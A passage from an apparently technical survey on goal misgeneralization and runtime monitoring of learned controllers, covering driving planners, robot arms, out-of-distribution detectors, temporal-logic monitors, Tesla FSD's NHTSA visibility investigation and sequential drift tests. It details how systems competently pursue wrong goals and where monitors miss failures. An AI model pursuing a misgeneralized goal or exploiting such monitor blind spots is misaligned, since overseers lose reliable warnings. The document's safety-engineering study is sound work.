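One common safeguard compares each input with the training data and raises an alarm if it looks unfamiliar. At the junction, the danger comes from the combination of a car pulling away and a motorcycle approaching. The safeguard may find nothing unfamiliar there, because the training images contain thousands of examples of each.

An alarm based on the system's internal state can also miss the problem. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help. Asking improved its performance, but when the decision to ask was based on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, and so could not signal that the coin had moved.

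A system can score well on competence while pursuing the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, would score well for avoiding monsters and finishing levels. Developers of driving software often score a planner by the average distance between its planned path and the path a human took. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which this score barely changed when researchers removed the perception input, because the car's own recent motion predicts most of the path. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) likewise notes that planners have scored competitively using only the car's own motion and navigation data. A planner could therefore score well without responding properly to other traffic.

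### Is a wrong goal just a wrong cue?

A sceptic could say that the agent learned the wrong cue, as image classifiers often do, and that calling the cue a goal adds nothing. Shah and colleagues make this objection easier to raise by stretching the term to cover image classifiers. One of their examples is a program trained to tell wolves from huskies that answered "wolf" whenever there was snow in the picture. Snow detection explains everything that program does, so there is no need to say it has a goal.

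The word "goal" is more useful when a system acts over many steps, because it helps us predict directed behaviour. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly. It kept going even though its inputs included the penalties it was collecting. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. The agent responded badly to both changes, but it used its navigation skills on the wrong task only in the first case.

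Koch and colleagues also tested whether they could distinguish these cases with a formula. They generated paths through a small grid and calculated the probability that each came from something seeking a goal rather than something reacting to the square in front of it. The probability was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. Because the researchers constructed the paths for this test, the result shows only that the distinction can be measured in a simple case.

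They also argue that incompetence can do only limited damage, and give the example of a self-driving car failing to brake, but that failure can kill someone. For vehicles, the better reason to distinguish incompetence from pursuing the wrong goal is practical. A car that weaves or stalls attracts attention and may trigger a fallback, while one that drives well towards the wrong goal may do neither, and more practice at steering won't correct the goal.

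### Measuring and reducing the effect

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured what share of training situations must distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in one corner. With ordinary training on randomly generated mazes, the mouse tended to head for the corner unless about 10 percent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10 percent, while one with cheese on a dish needed about 1 percent. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough for every task.

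The researchers propose training on situations with high regret, which is the best achievable reward minus the reward the system gets. A mouse that always runs to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and a regret near 1 when the cheese is far away. A second program, the adversary, searches for high-regret mazes and presents them more often, so rare mazes that expose the wrong goal become common in training. The researchers prove that a system whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum will also be within ε of the best score under any mix of the available situations.

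In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every version of this method worked when only 1 percent of the original mazes separated the goals. It was less reliable in the keys-and-chests task, where one version estimated the best achievable reward from the agent's own past scores, misjudged it, and did worse than ordinary training. The method also needs a correct reward in the rare situations and a way to produce those situations. If the cheese is always in the corner and the adversary can't move it, the adversary can't create a maze that separates the goals.

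Brown and Young trained agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, then retrained copies to reach another. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after retraining, even for features that the second goal did not share. A developer who retrains a controller to correct its goal should therefore test whether the old goal persists.

The experiments used one type of network, simple mazes and a single training run for each agent, so the agents' exact preferences may not carry over to other systems.

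### From games to deployed machines

Most of this evidence comes from games, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the effect. The examples show that a system can competently pursue the wrong goal, but not how often this happens. The cause is training data that fit more than one goal, which can also occur outside games. A self-driving car's training data may be far more varied, but they also contain far more features that could coincide with the right action.

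Robot arms are an intermediate case. In one simulated test on LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues instructed an arm to put salad dressing in a basket, but they had replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup. The arm picked up the soup. *LTM* (2026) reports a similar result with a physical robot that had to move a requested number of objects out of a box. The model π0.5 succeeded in 11.25 percent of attempts. It tended to keep removing objects until about as many were left as had usually remained in the training demonstrations. A version with a memory of its earlier actions succeeded in 82.5 percent.

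The physical robot behaves as if its goal were to leave the usual number. But it had no memory, so it may have been unable to keep count, in which case Shah and colleagues would call the problem a missing capability. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) found that general-purpose robot models rely on misleading cues, but did not identify which cues they learn from the largest datasets.

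Public records for vehicles are even less conclusive, since it's unclear from Waymo's account of its school bus incidents whether the cars' priorities were learned at all. The experiments justify testing vehicles for goal misgeneralization, but they can't show how often vehicles exhibit it.

### Tests that pull the goals apart

The most direct test separates the intended goal from whatever usually accompanies it. For the left turn, engineers could simulate a car ahead that always pulls out, and vary the gap before the next oncoming vehicle from two to ten seconds. A controller that responds to the gap will turn only when it is long enough, while one that copies the car ahead will turn every time.

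Testers need to repeat each case because the behavior may appear only occasionally. If a controller follows the car ahead into an unsafe gap 5 percent of the time, testers need 59 independent runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95).

*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes a test of this problem in robot arms. The researchers put one object in front of the arm and asked for either that object or a different one, with 20 attempts for each pairing of object and instruction. An arm that follows the instruction should leave the wrong object alone, but the models grasped the object in front of them almost regardless of which one was requested.

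Such tests work only if someone suspects the right companion. Twenty features that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations, so engineers can't try them all. Shah and colleagues add that some companions are conditions that never varied during training, which makes them especially easy to overlook.

### Changing one thing in a recorded scene

Engineers can also take a scene from a car's log, alter one feature and run the planner again. If removing a billboard changes the planned path, the planner may be using the billboard as a cue.

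Guo and colleagues tested SparseDrive, a planner that learned by imitating human drivers, by removing one detected object at a time and measuring how far the plan moved. They compared each shift with a score for whether the object could physically matter, based on its type, its overlap with the car's path and the time until a collision. On average, objects that could matter had 9.5 times as much influence as those that couldn't. But in some individual scenes, an irrelevant object shifted the plan as much as a real hazard did. When they suppressed the irrelevant objects, the usual path-distance scores changed by less than 0.1 m, so those scores would not have revealed the problem.

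The physical score has its own weakness because it ignores traffic law. It would rate a school bus stopped on the other side of the road as irrelevant, since the bus doesn't overlap the car's path and the two aren't about to collide, but the law may require the car to stop for it. Engineers would have to add such legal causes by hand.

Removing objects one at a time can also mislead. If two pedestrians are crossing and either one alone would make the car stop, the car still stops when one is removed, so neither seems to matter. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) avoids this by starting with an empty road and adding one object at a time.

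Some tests change an event instead of removing an object. In a sample from *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a car is travelling at 5.86 m/s past a truck parked on the other side of the road. The model under test must say whether the car could have kept going without steering if the truck had drifted half a lane towards the centre line. It must also give the car's new path, so evaluators can check whether the two answers agree. The change is described only in words, though, and a model might respond differently to a camera image of a drifting truck.

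### Inferring the goal from behaviour

Instead of testing one suspected cue, researchers can try to work out the goal from many choices. The general method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. Brown and Young used a simple form of it. They gave each object a score and assumed that an agent picks object A over object B with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

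If the intended object scores 1 and another scores 3, the agent should choose the intended one about 12 percent of the time. The researchers observed choices between pairs of objects in 276 test environments, with 100 runs in each. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This accuracy is also some of the best evidence that "goal" describes more than a single misleading cue, because training did not require the agents to choose consistently among new objects.

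The method has the same problem that caused the failure, because no recording of actions, however long, can distinguish two goals that lead to the same actions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds that behaviour also doesn't determine how the system models the world. A car that drives towards a cyclist may give cyclists too little weight, or its software may have predicted that this one would turn off the road. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites proofs that such errors, and changes in conditions, strictly limit what anyone can infer. Brown and Young succeeded because they controlled which choices the agents faced and knew what the agents could see, whereas someone working from ordinary traffic logs has neither advantage.

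### Monitoring written requirements

After release, a specification monitor can compare a system's behaviour with a written requirement while the system runs. The comparison doesn't require knowing which goal the system has learned or whether its inputs resemble its training data. In CoinRun, a monitor with the rule "reach the coin before the end of the level" would flag every run in which the agent reaches the end without reaching the coin.

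Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements have the form *f*(*x*(*t*)) ≥ 0, where *x*(*t*) is the signal at time *t*, and operators such as "always" and "eventually" combine them over a period. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites a 2004 paper by Maler and Nickovic on monitoring with this notation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests, uses it for traffic.

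Each rule also has a robustness value, which measures by how much the behaviour meets or breaks it. For "always keep at least 2 m away", robustness is the smallest value of distance minus 2 over the period. Distances of 5, 3 and 1.5 m give 3, 1 and −0.5, so the robustness is −0.5 and the car has broken the rule. For "eventually", the monitor takes the largest value instead. With the same distances, "eventually be at least 4 m away" has a robustness of 1.

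A conditional rule works in a similar way. Ignoring braking time, the rule "if the school bus's stop arm is out, the car's speed is at most 0.1 m/s" is equivalent to "the arm is folded, or the speed is at most 0.1 m/s". The robustness of "or" is the larger of its two parts' values. Suppose the first value is 1 if the arm is folded and −1 if it is out. If a car passes an extended arm at 2 m/s, the second value is 0.1 − 2 = −1.9, so the larger value is −1. Because this is negative, the monitor raises an alarm, even if a new prediction model has led the planner to move the car.

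Taking the smallest value makes "always" rules sensitive to noise. Suppose a car stays 2.5 m from a wall and its distance readings have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. A single reading has only about a 0.6 percent chance of falling below 2 m, but if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 readings does is about 46 percent. Engineers can require several low readings in a row, but this delays the alarm.

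Some rules also take time to judge. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) defines a rule's horizon as the earliest time by which its outcome is certain to be known. If a car must stop within three seconds, the monitor may be unable to report a violation until all three have passed. A minimum-distance rule at the junction can also give a late warning, because it might be broken only when a crash is already unavoidable. A rule against entering the junction when an oncoming vehicle is, for example, less than four seconds away would give an earlier warning.

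The monitor checks only the rules that someone has written down. If no rule requires keeping a gap from oncoming motorcycles, the car can cut in front of one without triggering an alarm. The monitor also depends on the measurements it receives. If a sensor reports the last distance in the first example as 2.5 m instead of 1.5 m, the robustness becomes 0.5 and the monitor doesn't detect the violation. A monitor with its own radar could detect a motorcycle that the cameras missed, unless spray from a passing truck had covered the radar too.

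## Can a system recognise inputs it should not trust?

A specification monitor can miss a violation when its measurements are wrong, so engineers also want to know when the inputs or the model interpreting them become unreliable. An out-of-distribution detector is a runtime monitor that looks for inputs unlike those in the training data. It gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

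*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector built for European roads to show what an out-of-distribution monitor has to find. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operating domain. European signs are inside it, but the model may have failed to learn one sign because few training images include it, and another because of how the developers configured its training. A monitor that checked only whether the car was still in Europe would miss both of these failures.

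Faulty equipment can also produce unfamiliar inputs. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred cameras, sensor mountings that vibrate more as they wear, and software that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit.

### Model confidence

The cheapest score comes from the model's own output. A classifier calculates a number *z*ₖ for each class *k*, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

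*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) ÷ (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + … + e^(*z*ₙ))

The detector treats the largest probability as the classifier's confidence and raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold. Mahato and Ren trace this method to a 2017 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel. If the classifier gives an image scores of 4 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for cyclist, it is 94 percent confident that the image shows a car. If the scores are 1.2, 1 and 0.8, its confidence is only 40 percent. Beyond the classifier itself, the method needs only some data for choosing the threshold.

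Softmax is weak here because it compares the classes only with one another. If an overturned trailer scores 8 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for cyclist, softmax gives car a confidence of 99.9 percent, because the trailer looks even less like a pedestrian or a cyclist. The formula cannot assign any probability to the object being none of the three.

An unfamiliar input can make a network more confident. With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference between their scores. In the last layer of a typical network, that difference is a weighted sum of features plus a constant. If the constant is zero, an input that triples every feature also triples the difference. Tripling the difference from 2 to 6 raises confidence from 88 to 99.8 percent.

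Engineers can make a model's confidence less extreme by dividing its raw scores by a constant called the temperature. With two classes, this doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, so a confident mistake still ranks above many correct answers. Engineers can choose the temperature so that answers given with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time, but this may not hold when conditions change. Mahato and Ren cite earlier work showing that uncertainty estimates can get worse under distribution shift.

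### Distance from the training data

Another approach ignores the answer and looks at the features inside the network. Engineers run the training images through the model, record the feature vector *h* for each, and calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ. The covariance matrix describes how much each feature varies and which features tend to rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new input is

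*D* = √((*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)).

With a single feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also reflects how unusual the combination of values is. Suppose one feature responds to wheels and another to headlights, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An image with values of 2 and 2 has a distance of 2.1. An image with values of 2 and −2 is just as far from the mean in a straight line, but its Mahalanobis distance is 8.9, because a high wheel value rarely occurs with a low headlight value in the training data.

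The method needs access to the network's internals and enough data to estimate the covariance matrix Σ. With 1,000 features, Σ has 500,500 separate entries, and engineers need more than 1,000 examples just to invert it without a correction.

A single mean can also be misleading. Suppose one feature clusters around −5 in daytime images and +5 in night images, with equal numbers of each and a standard deviation of 1 within each cluster. The overall mean is 0, where there are almost no images. An image taken at dusk with a value of 0 would get a distance of 0, while a typical daytime image would get about 1. Measuring the distance to the nearest cluster instead puts the dusk image five standard deviations away. For a classifier, engineers often use one cluster for each class.

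No distance formula can recover information that the network has discarded. Training rewards features that help with the task, so two very different objects can end up with nearly the same features. If the network represents the overturned trailer with the features of a car, the trailer's distance will be small and the model will also be confident. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's internal state apparently did not represent the coin.

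### Disagreement within a group of models

Developers can also train several models on the same task, each from a different random starting point, and measure how much they disagree. If *M* models give probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_M that a pedestrian is present, and their average is *p̄*, the disagreement is the variance

((*p*₁ − *p̄*)² + … + (*p*_M − *p̄*)²) ÷ *M*.

Comparing the predictions of several models can separate two kinds of doubt. If five models all give a class a probability of 0.5, the variance is zero, which suggests that the image itself is ambiguous. If they give 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.092. This spread suggests that the image is unfamiliar, because the training data were not enough to make the models interpret it the same way.

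Five models need about five times the computing power of one, which is a serious drawback in a car that must process many images a second. The models can also fail together. If no training image shows an overturned trailer, all five may learn the same misleading cue and classify the road as empty with high confidence. Because the models agree in this common-cause failure, the detector cannot catch it by measuring their disagreement.

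### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 lies outside the operating domain, and a detector catches 95 percent of those scenes with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Among a million scenes, the numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 95 | 5 | 100 |
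| Inside the domain | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94 percent. Catching every scene outside the domain would raise this only slightly, to 100 of 10,099 alarms, which is still under 1 percent. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

If a scene lasts one second, the car gets a false alarm about every 100 seconds. A human supervisor would probably learn to ignore these alarms, and a car that stopped for each one would be useless and sometimes dangerous.

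The same detector's alarms are correct much more often where unfamiliar scenes are common. If one scene in ten is outside the domain, 91 percent of alarms are correct. In the original example, the chance that a scene is outside the domain falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 198,000 when the detector raises no alarm.

### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

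AUROC doesn't depend on how rare bad inputs are, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how many of their alarms are false. If the scores for good and bad inputs follow normal distributions of equal width, the detector in the example has an AUROC of 0.9975, which most researchers would call excellent, even though more than 99 percent of its alarms are false.

Turning a ranking into an alarm requires choosing a threshold. Conformal prediction can set one with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Engineers score, say, 999 ordinary inputs that they did not use for training, and set the threshold at the 990th lowest score. A new ordinary input then has at most a 1 percent chance of scoring higher.

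The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers. It also assumes that the new input and the 999 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Mahato and Ren point out that this assumption can fail when successive inputs depend on one another or conditions change. Both happen in a moving car, and the detector is meant to find changes in conditions.

### Evidence from successive frames

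A car can use several images to decide whether a scene is outside its domain. Suppose the detection rate of 95 percent and the false-alarm rate of 1 percent apply to single frames, and errors are independent from one frame to the next. The odds that the scene is outside the domain start at 1 to 9,999, and each alarm multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.01, or 95. The probability is 0.94 percent after one alarm, 47 percent after two, and 98.8 percent after three.

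Requiring three alarms in a row would miss 14 percent of the scenes outside the domain, because one missed frame breaks the sequence. Requiring alarms in any three of five frames catches 99.9 percent of these scenes and lowers the false alarm rate to about 1 in 100,000. At ten frames a second, the third alarm comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m in that time.

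Errors in successive frames are unlikely to be independent, though, because the frames show nearly the same scene. If a mural on a wall triggers a false alarm in one frame, it will probably keep doing so until the car has passed it. If a tenth of the false alarms have a cause that lasts for all five frames, the false alarm rate can't fall below about 0.1 percent, and only about 9 percent of the alarms are real, compared with 91 percent if all errors were independent. Engineers therefore need to measure false alarms over whole drives. Slow changes over days or weeks need different tests, which gather data for longer.

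### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

An input can be unfamiliar without being dangerous. A bus painted as a giant fish may look like nothing in the training data, but a self-driving car only needs to recognise that something large is in the way. Familiar inputs can also precede a failure, as when a car ahead pulls out while a motorcycle is approaching. Mahato and Ren also say that, for robots, novelty alone is not the right thing to detect.

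Their experiments with OpenVLA show both cases. A perfect detector of altered images would have raised an alarm in all 100 runs with altered colours, even though every run succeeded. It would have raised no alarm in the 43 runs that failed with unaltered images.

For safety, it is more useful to know whether the whole system is about to fail than whether one component has made an error. If an aircraft's software misjudges its position by a metre in the middle of a runway, the error has little effect, but the same error near the edge could take the aircraft onto the grass.

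### Training a monitor on failures of the whole loop

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, trained a monitor to recognise images that lead a controller to steer an aircraft off the runway. The aircraft was a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s. A neural network used images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple formula converted these estimates into a steering command.

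The researchers used reachability analysis to find the starting positions from which the controller would eventually fail. Let *l* be the distance to the edge of the runway, counted as negative once the aircraft has left it. For each starting state *x*, they calculated

*V*(*x*) = the smallest value of *l* along the path that the controller would take from *x*.

If the aircraft would pass 3 m and then 1 m from the edge before ending up 0.5 m outside it, *V* is −0.5. The states with *V* at or below zero make up the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which this controller fails within a given time, here eight seconds.

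No formula describes what the camera sees, so the researchers used a flight simulator to render the view from each point on a grid of 101 sideways positions, 101 positions along the runway and 101 headings, and recorded the controller's command for each image. They repeated this for all 12 combinations of three runways, two times of day and two cloud conditions. Then they sampled 20,000 states for each combination and automatically labelled each image by whether its state lay inside the tube. They trained an ordinary image classifier on the resulting 240,000 images.

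While the aircraft is taxiing, the monitor receives only the camera image. The researchers tested it at a new time of day and at two airports absent from the training data. It detected between 90.3 and 97.4 percent of the dangerous images, and its overall accuracy ranged from 89.7 to 98.2 percent. It did worst at San Francisco, one of the new airports, where both figures were around 90 percent.

The monitor flagged a daytime image taken near the edge of the runway but accepted a similar image at night, because the runway lights helped the controller estimate the aircraft's position correctly. It also flagged images in which the controller mistook other markings for the centreline. Gupta and colleagues report that the monitor outperformed both a method that flags inputs when a group of models disagree and a monitor trained to detect large errors in the position estimate.

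The approach depends on a realistic simulator and on describing the vehicle with only a few quantities. A grid with 101 values for each of three quantities has about a million points. With six quantities it would have about a trillion, and a car in traffic needs many more than six because the other vehicles move too. The monitor is specific to one controller, so a software update that changes how the controller fails would require new labels. It may also miss failures that occur only in conditions nobody simulated.

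### Early warning signals in OpenVLA

Mahato and Ren looked inside a model for signs that it was about to fail. They used a version of OpenVLA trained on LIBERO tasks and ran five of those tasks 20 times under each condition. At every step, they recorded the activations (internal values) in one layer of the network without changing the model.

For each failed run, they set the time of failure as the first moment the robot picked up the wrong object, dropped an object or stopped making progress, or as the end of the run if none of these happened. They then trained a probe, a simple logistic regression, to tell activations in the last 20 steps before failure apart from those recorded much earlier or in successful runs. They trained it on runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the image.

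For comparison, they built a simpler monitor from the average difference between failed and successful runs. The table gives results for three layers, counting a step as close to failure if the run failed within the next 15 steps. Precision is the share of flagged steps that were close to failure, averaged over possible thresholds (the area under the precision-recall curve). The last row comes from runs with unaltered images.

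| | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, AUROC | 0.952 | 0.801 | 0.972 |
| Probe, average precision | 0.229 | 0.092 | 0.352 |
| Simpler monitor, AUROC | 0.666 | 0.585 | 0.654 |
| Probe, warnings per unaltered run | 3.97 | 4.32 | 3.32 |

The probe on layer 16 ranked the steps very well. Another method added small random shifts to the image and measured how much the robot's action varied. Its AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing, so the robot's actions varied about as much before a failure as at other times.

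But the good ranking did not produce a usable alarm. Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 5 percent of scores from unaltered runs exceeded it, and the best probe still averaged 3.32 warnings per run. Some of these may have been correct, because the robot often failed even with unaltered images. But if it failed in 43 percent of runs, as it did in the main test, one correct warning for each failure would still leave almost three unnecessary warnings per run.

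The AUROC is probably too high. The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so Mahato and Ren say their results show that the steps can be separated in hindsight, not that the probe can predict failure in new runs. When they applied the probe to images shifted sideways or up and down, its AUROC fell to 0.689. They also chose the warning threshold on the same runs they used to count the warnings.

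Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the probe may be responding to poor image quality or to the robot's progress through the task rather than to failure. In a failed run, the steps just before failure come late, so a monitor that only tracked time could also rank them accurately. The failure times were assigned automatically and nobody checked them by hand, and a run that ends in a timeout may have become hopeless much earlier. The study covered only three of the model's 32 layers and did not test whether a warning could help the robot recover.

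### The detector in a safety argument

A safety case usually covers only the system's operating domain. According to Hodge and colleagues, nobody can assume that its guarantees hold outside that domain, so the safety case also needs evidence that the system will recognise when it has left it. They want monitoring throughout the system's life, with a record of anything that would invalidate the safety case and a plan for responding to each kind of alert.

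The argument therefore has to include the detector's error rates. In the earlier example, 1 scene in 10,000 is outside the domain and the detector misses 5 percent of those, so 1 scene in 200,000 is outside the domain and undetected. With one-second scenes, that is about once every 56 hours of driving. The developer would need to show that such scenes rarely lead to a crash, or add another safeguard.

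To establish the 5 percent figure, a developer has to test the detector in conditions that are likely to occur and to cause harm. A convenient set of strange images isn't enough, because a detector that easily flags photographs of animals as unfamiliar may miss light fog. The test also has to measure whether the alarm comes early enough for the car or driver to respond.

### Tesla's degradation detection

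Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on this kind of detector in ordinary traffic. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must supervise it. When Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when camera visibility was too poor and warn the driver. The case is therefore relevant to the dispute over camera-only driving.

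NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and planned to examine six more recent incidents. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions,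 and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A warning immediately before a crash is little more useful than no warning. In a 2026 letter to Tesla (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*), NHTSA said that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they needed to intervene.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. This suggests that the other six would have happened even with the update. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency's concern covers both the original and the updated detector.

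According to NHTSA, Tesla has also said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the performance loss from glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim. If the technique works, it would reduce the need for an alarm in glare, but a camera still can't record light that fog or dust has blocked.

These documents don't show how often the detector fails. Nine crashes are few among millions of cars, but calculating a miss rate requires knowing how often FSD drove in such conditions and how often the detector worked. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes in a uniform way, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

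In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked for much of the missing information, including the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct non-alarms for both versions of the detector, along with their thresholds. It asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had caused more misses. It also asked about a 2024 update that changed the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. Such a change can make frequent false alarms less annoying but also make a real alarm easier to overlook.

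Glare and fog are much more common than the 1-in-10,000 scenes in the earlier example, so at the same error rates, a larger share of alarms should be correct. The harder problem may be deciding how much glare should trigger an alarm, since mild glare occurs on most sunny days and is usually harmless.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including the one about reducing false detections. The public may not see all the answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) explains that an earlier response has no public version because Tesla asked in 2025 for all of it to be treated as confidential.

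As of early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation. An engineering analysis is usually the last step before either, and the agency typically finishes one within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. On that schedule, a decision would come by September 2027.

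## How can slow change be detected while a system runs?

A detector that scores one image at a time can catch sudden glare or fog, but it may miss a camera lens that grows slightly hazier every month. Suppose a car gives each scene a blur score, and with a clean lens these scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The detector raises an alarm at scores above 3, which occur in 0.13 percent of scenes. If haze adds 0.2 to every score, that share rises only to 0.26 percent, and nearly every score stays within the usual range for a clean lens. The change is much clearer in the average score. Over 1,000 independent scenes, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a rise of 0.2 is more than six standard deviations.

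To detect slow change, a monitor has to combine many observations and run for months. Ordinary statistical tests are not designed to run that long.

### Why repeated tests end in a false alarm

A significance test limits the chance of a false alarm when someone runs it once, on an amount of data chosen in advance. Suppose a car runs such a test every minute on fresh data, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each time. If nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 45 percent after an hour (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) and 99 percent after eight hours.

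The chance of a false alarm grows more slowly if each test uses all the data since the car's release, because successive tests share most of their data. But a false alarm is still certain eventually, since a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the standardised average will cross any fixed threshold.

Engineers could make each test stricter. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 1 percent over a year, each of the 525,600 tests would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 53 million, and the guarantee would cover only that year.

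### A score that stays valid

A better method keeps a single score that starts at 1. After each observation, the monitor multiplies the score by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that observation if the feared change has happened divided by its probability if nothing has changed.

Suppose a developer tolerates errors in 1 percent of a car's predictions and fears a rise to 3 percent. An error might mean that a cyclist ended up more than a metre from the predicted position. Each error multiplies the score by 0.03 ÷ 0.01 = 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.97 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.98. If the error rate is still 1 percent, the average multiplier is

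0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97 ÷ 0.99) = 1,

so the expected score stays at 1.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) compares such a score to the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and has no favourable bets. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent. This is because the average wealth of many such gamblers can't rise above 1, as it would if they all stopped on reaching 100 and more than 1 percent of them got there.

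The limit holds for as long as the monitor runs, so an engineer can check the score as often as they like. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses the same inequality to test whether a correction for label shift fits new data, also without adjusting for repeated checks.

If the true error rate rises to 3 percent, the logarithm of the score rises on average by

0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97 ÷ 0.99) = 0.0132

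per observation, and it has to reach ln 100, or 4.6. An alarm therefore takes roughly 350 observations, including 10 or 11 errors.

Smaller changes take longer to detect. At a true rate of 2 percent, the monitor takes about 2,300 observations to raise an alarm. Below about 1.8 percent, the score tends to fall, so the monitor may never raise one. To detect a rise to 1.5 percent, a developer has to put that rate into the likelihood ratio.

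The guarantee also requires that the chance of an error, given everything that has already happened, is at most 1 percent. Consecutive camera frames rarely meet this condition, because errors come in bursts. Five errors in a row multiply the score by 243, so one confusing mural could trigger an alarm. Counting one observation per scene instead of one per frame reduces the problem.

### What happens during the delay

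While the score rises, the car keeps driving with three times the tolerated error rate. At one observation a second, 350 observations take about six minutes. If the monitor counts only left turns across traffic and the car makes 20 a day, collecting 350 observations takes two and a half weeks. The developer has to accept about ten errors before the alarm, so the monitor should count minor errors rather than crashes. Other safeguards have to deal with anything that could injure someone in the meantime.

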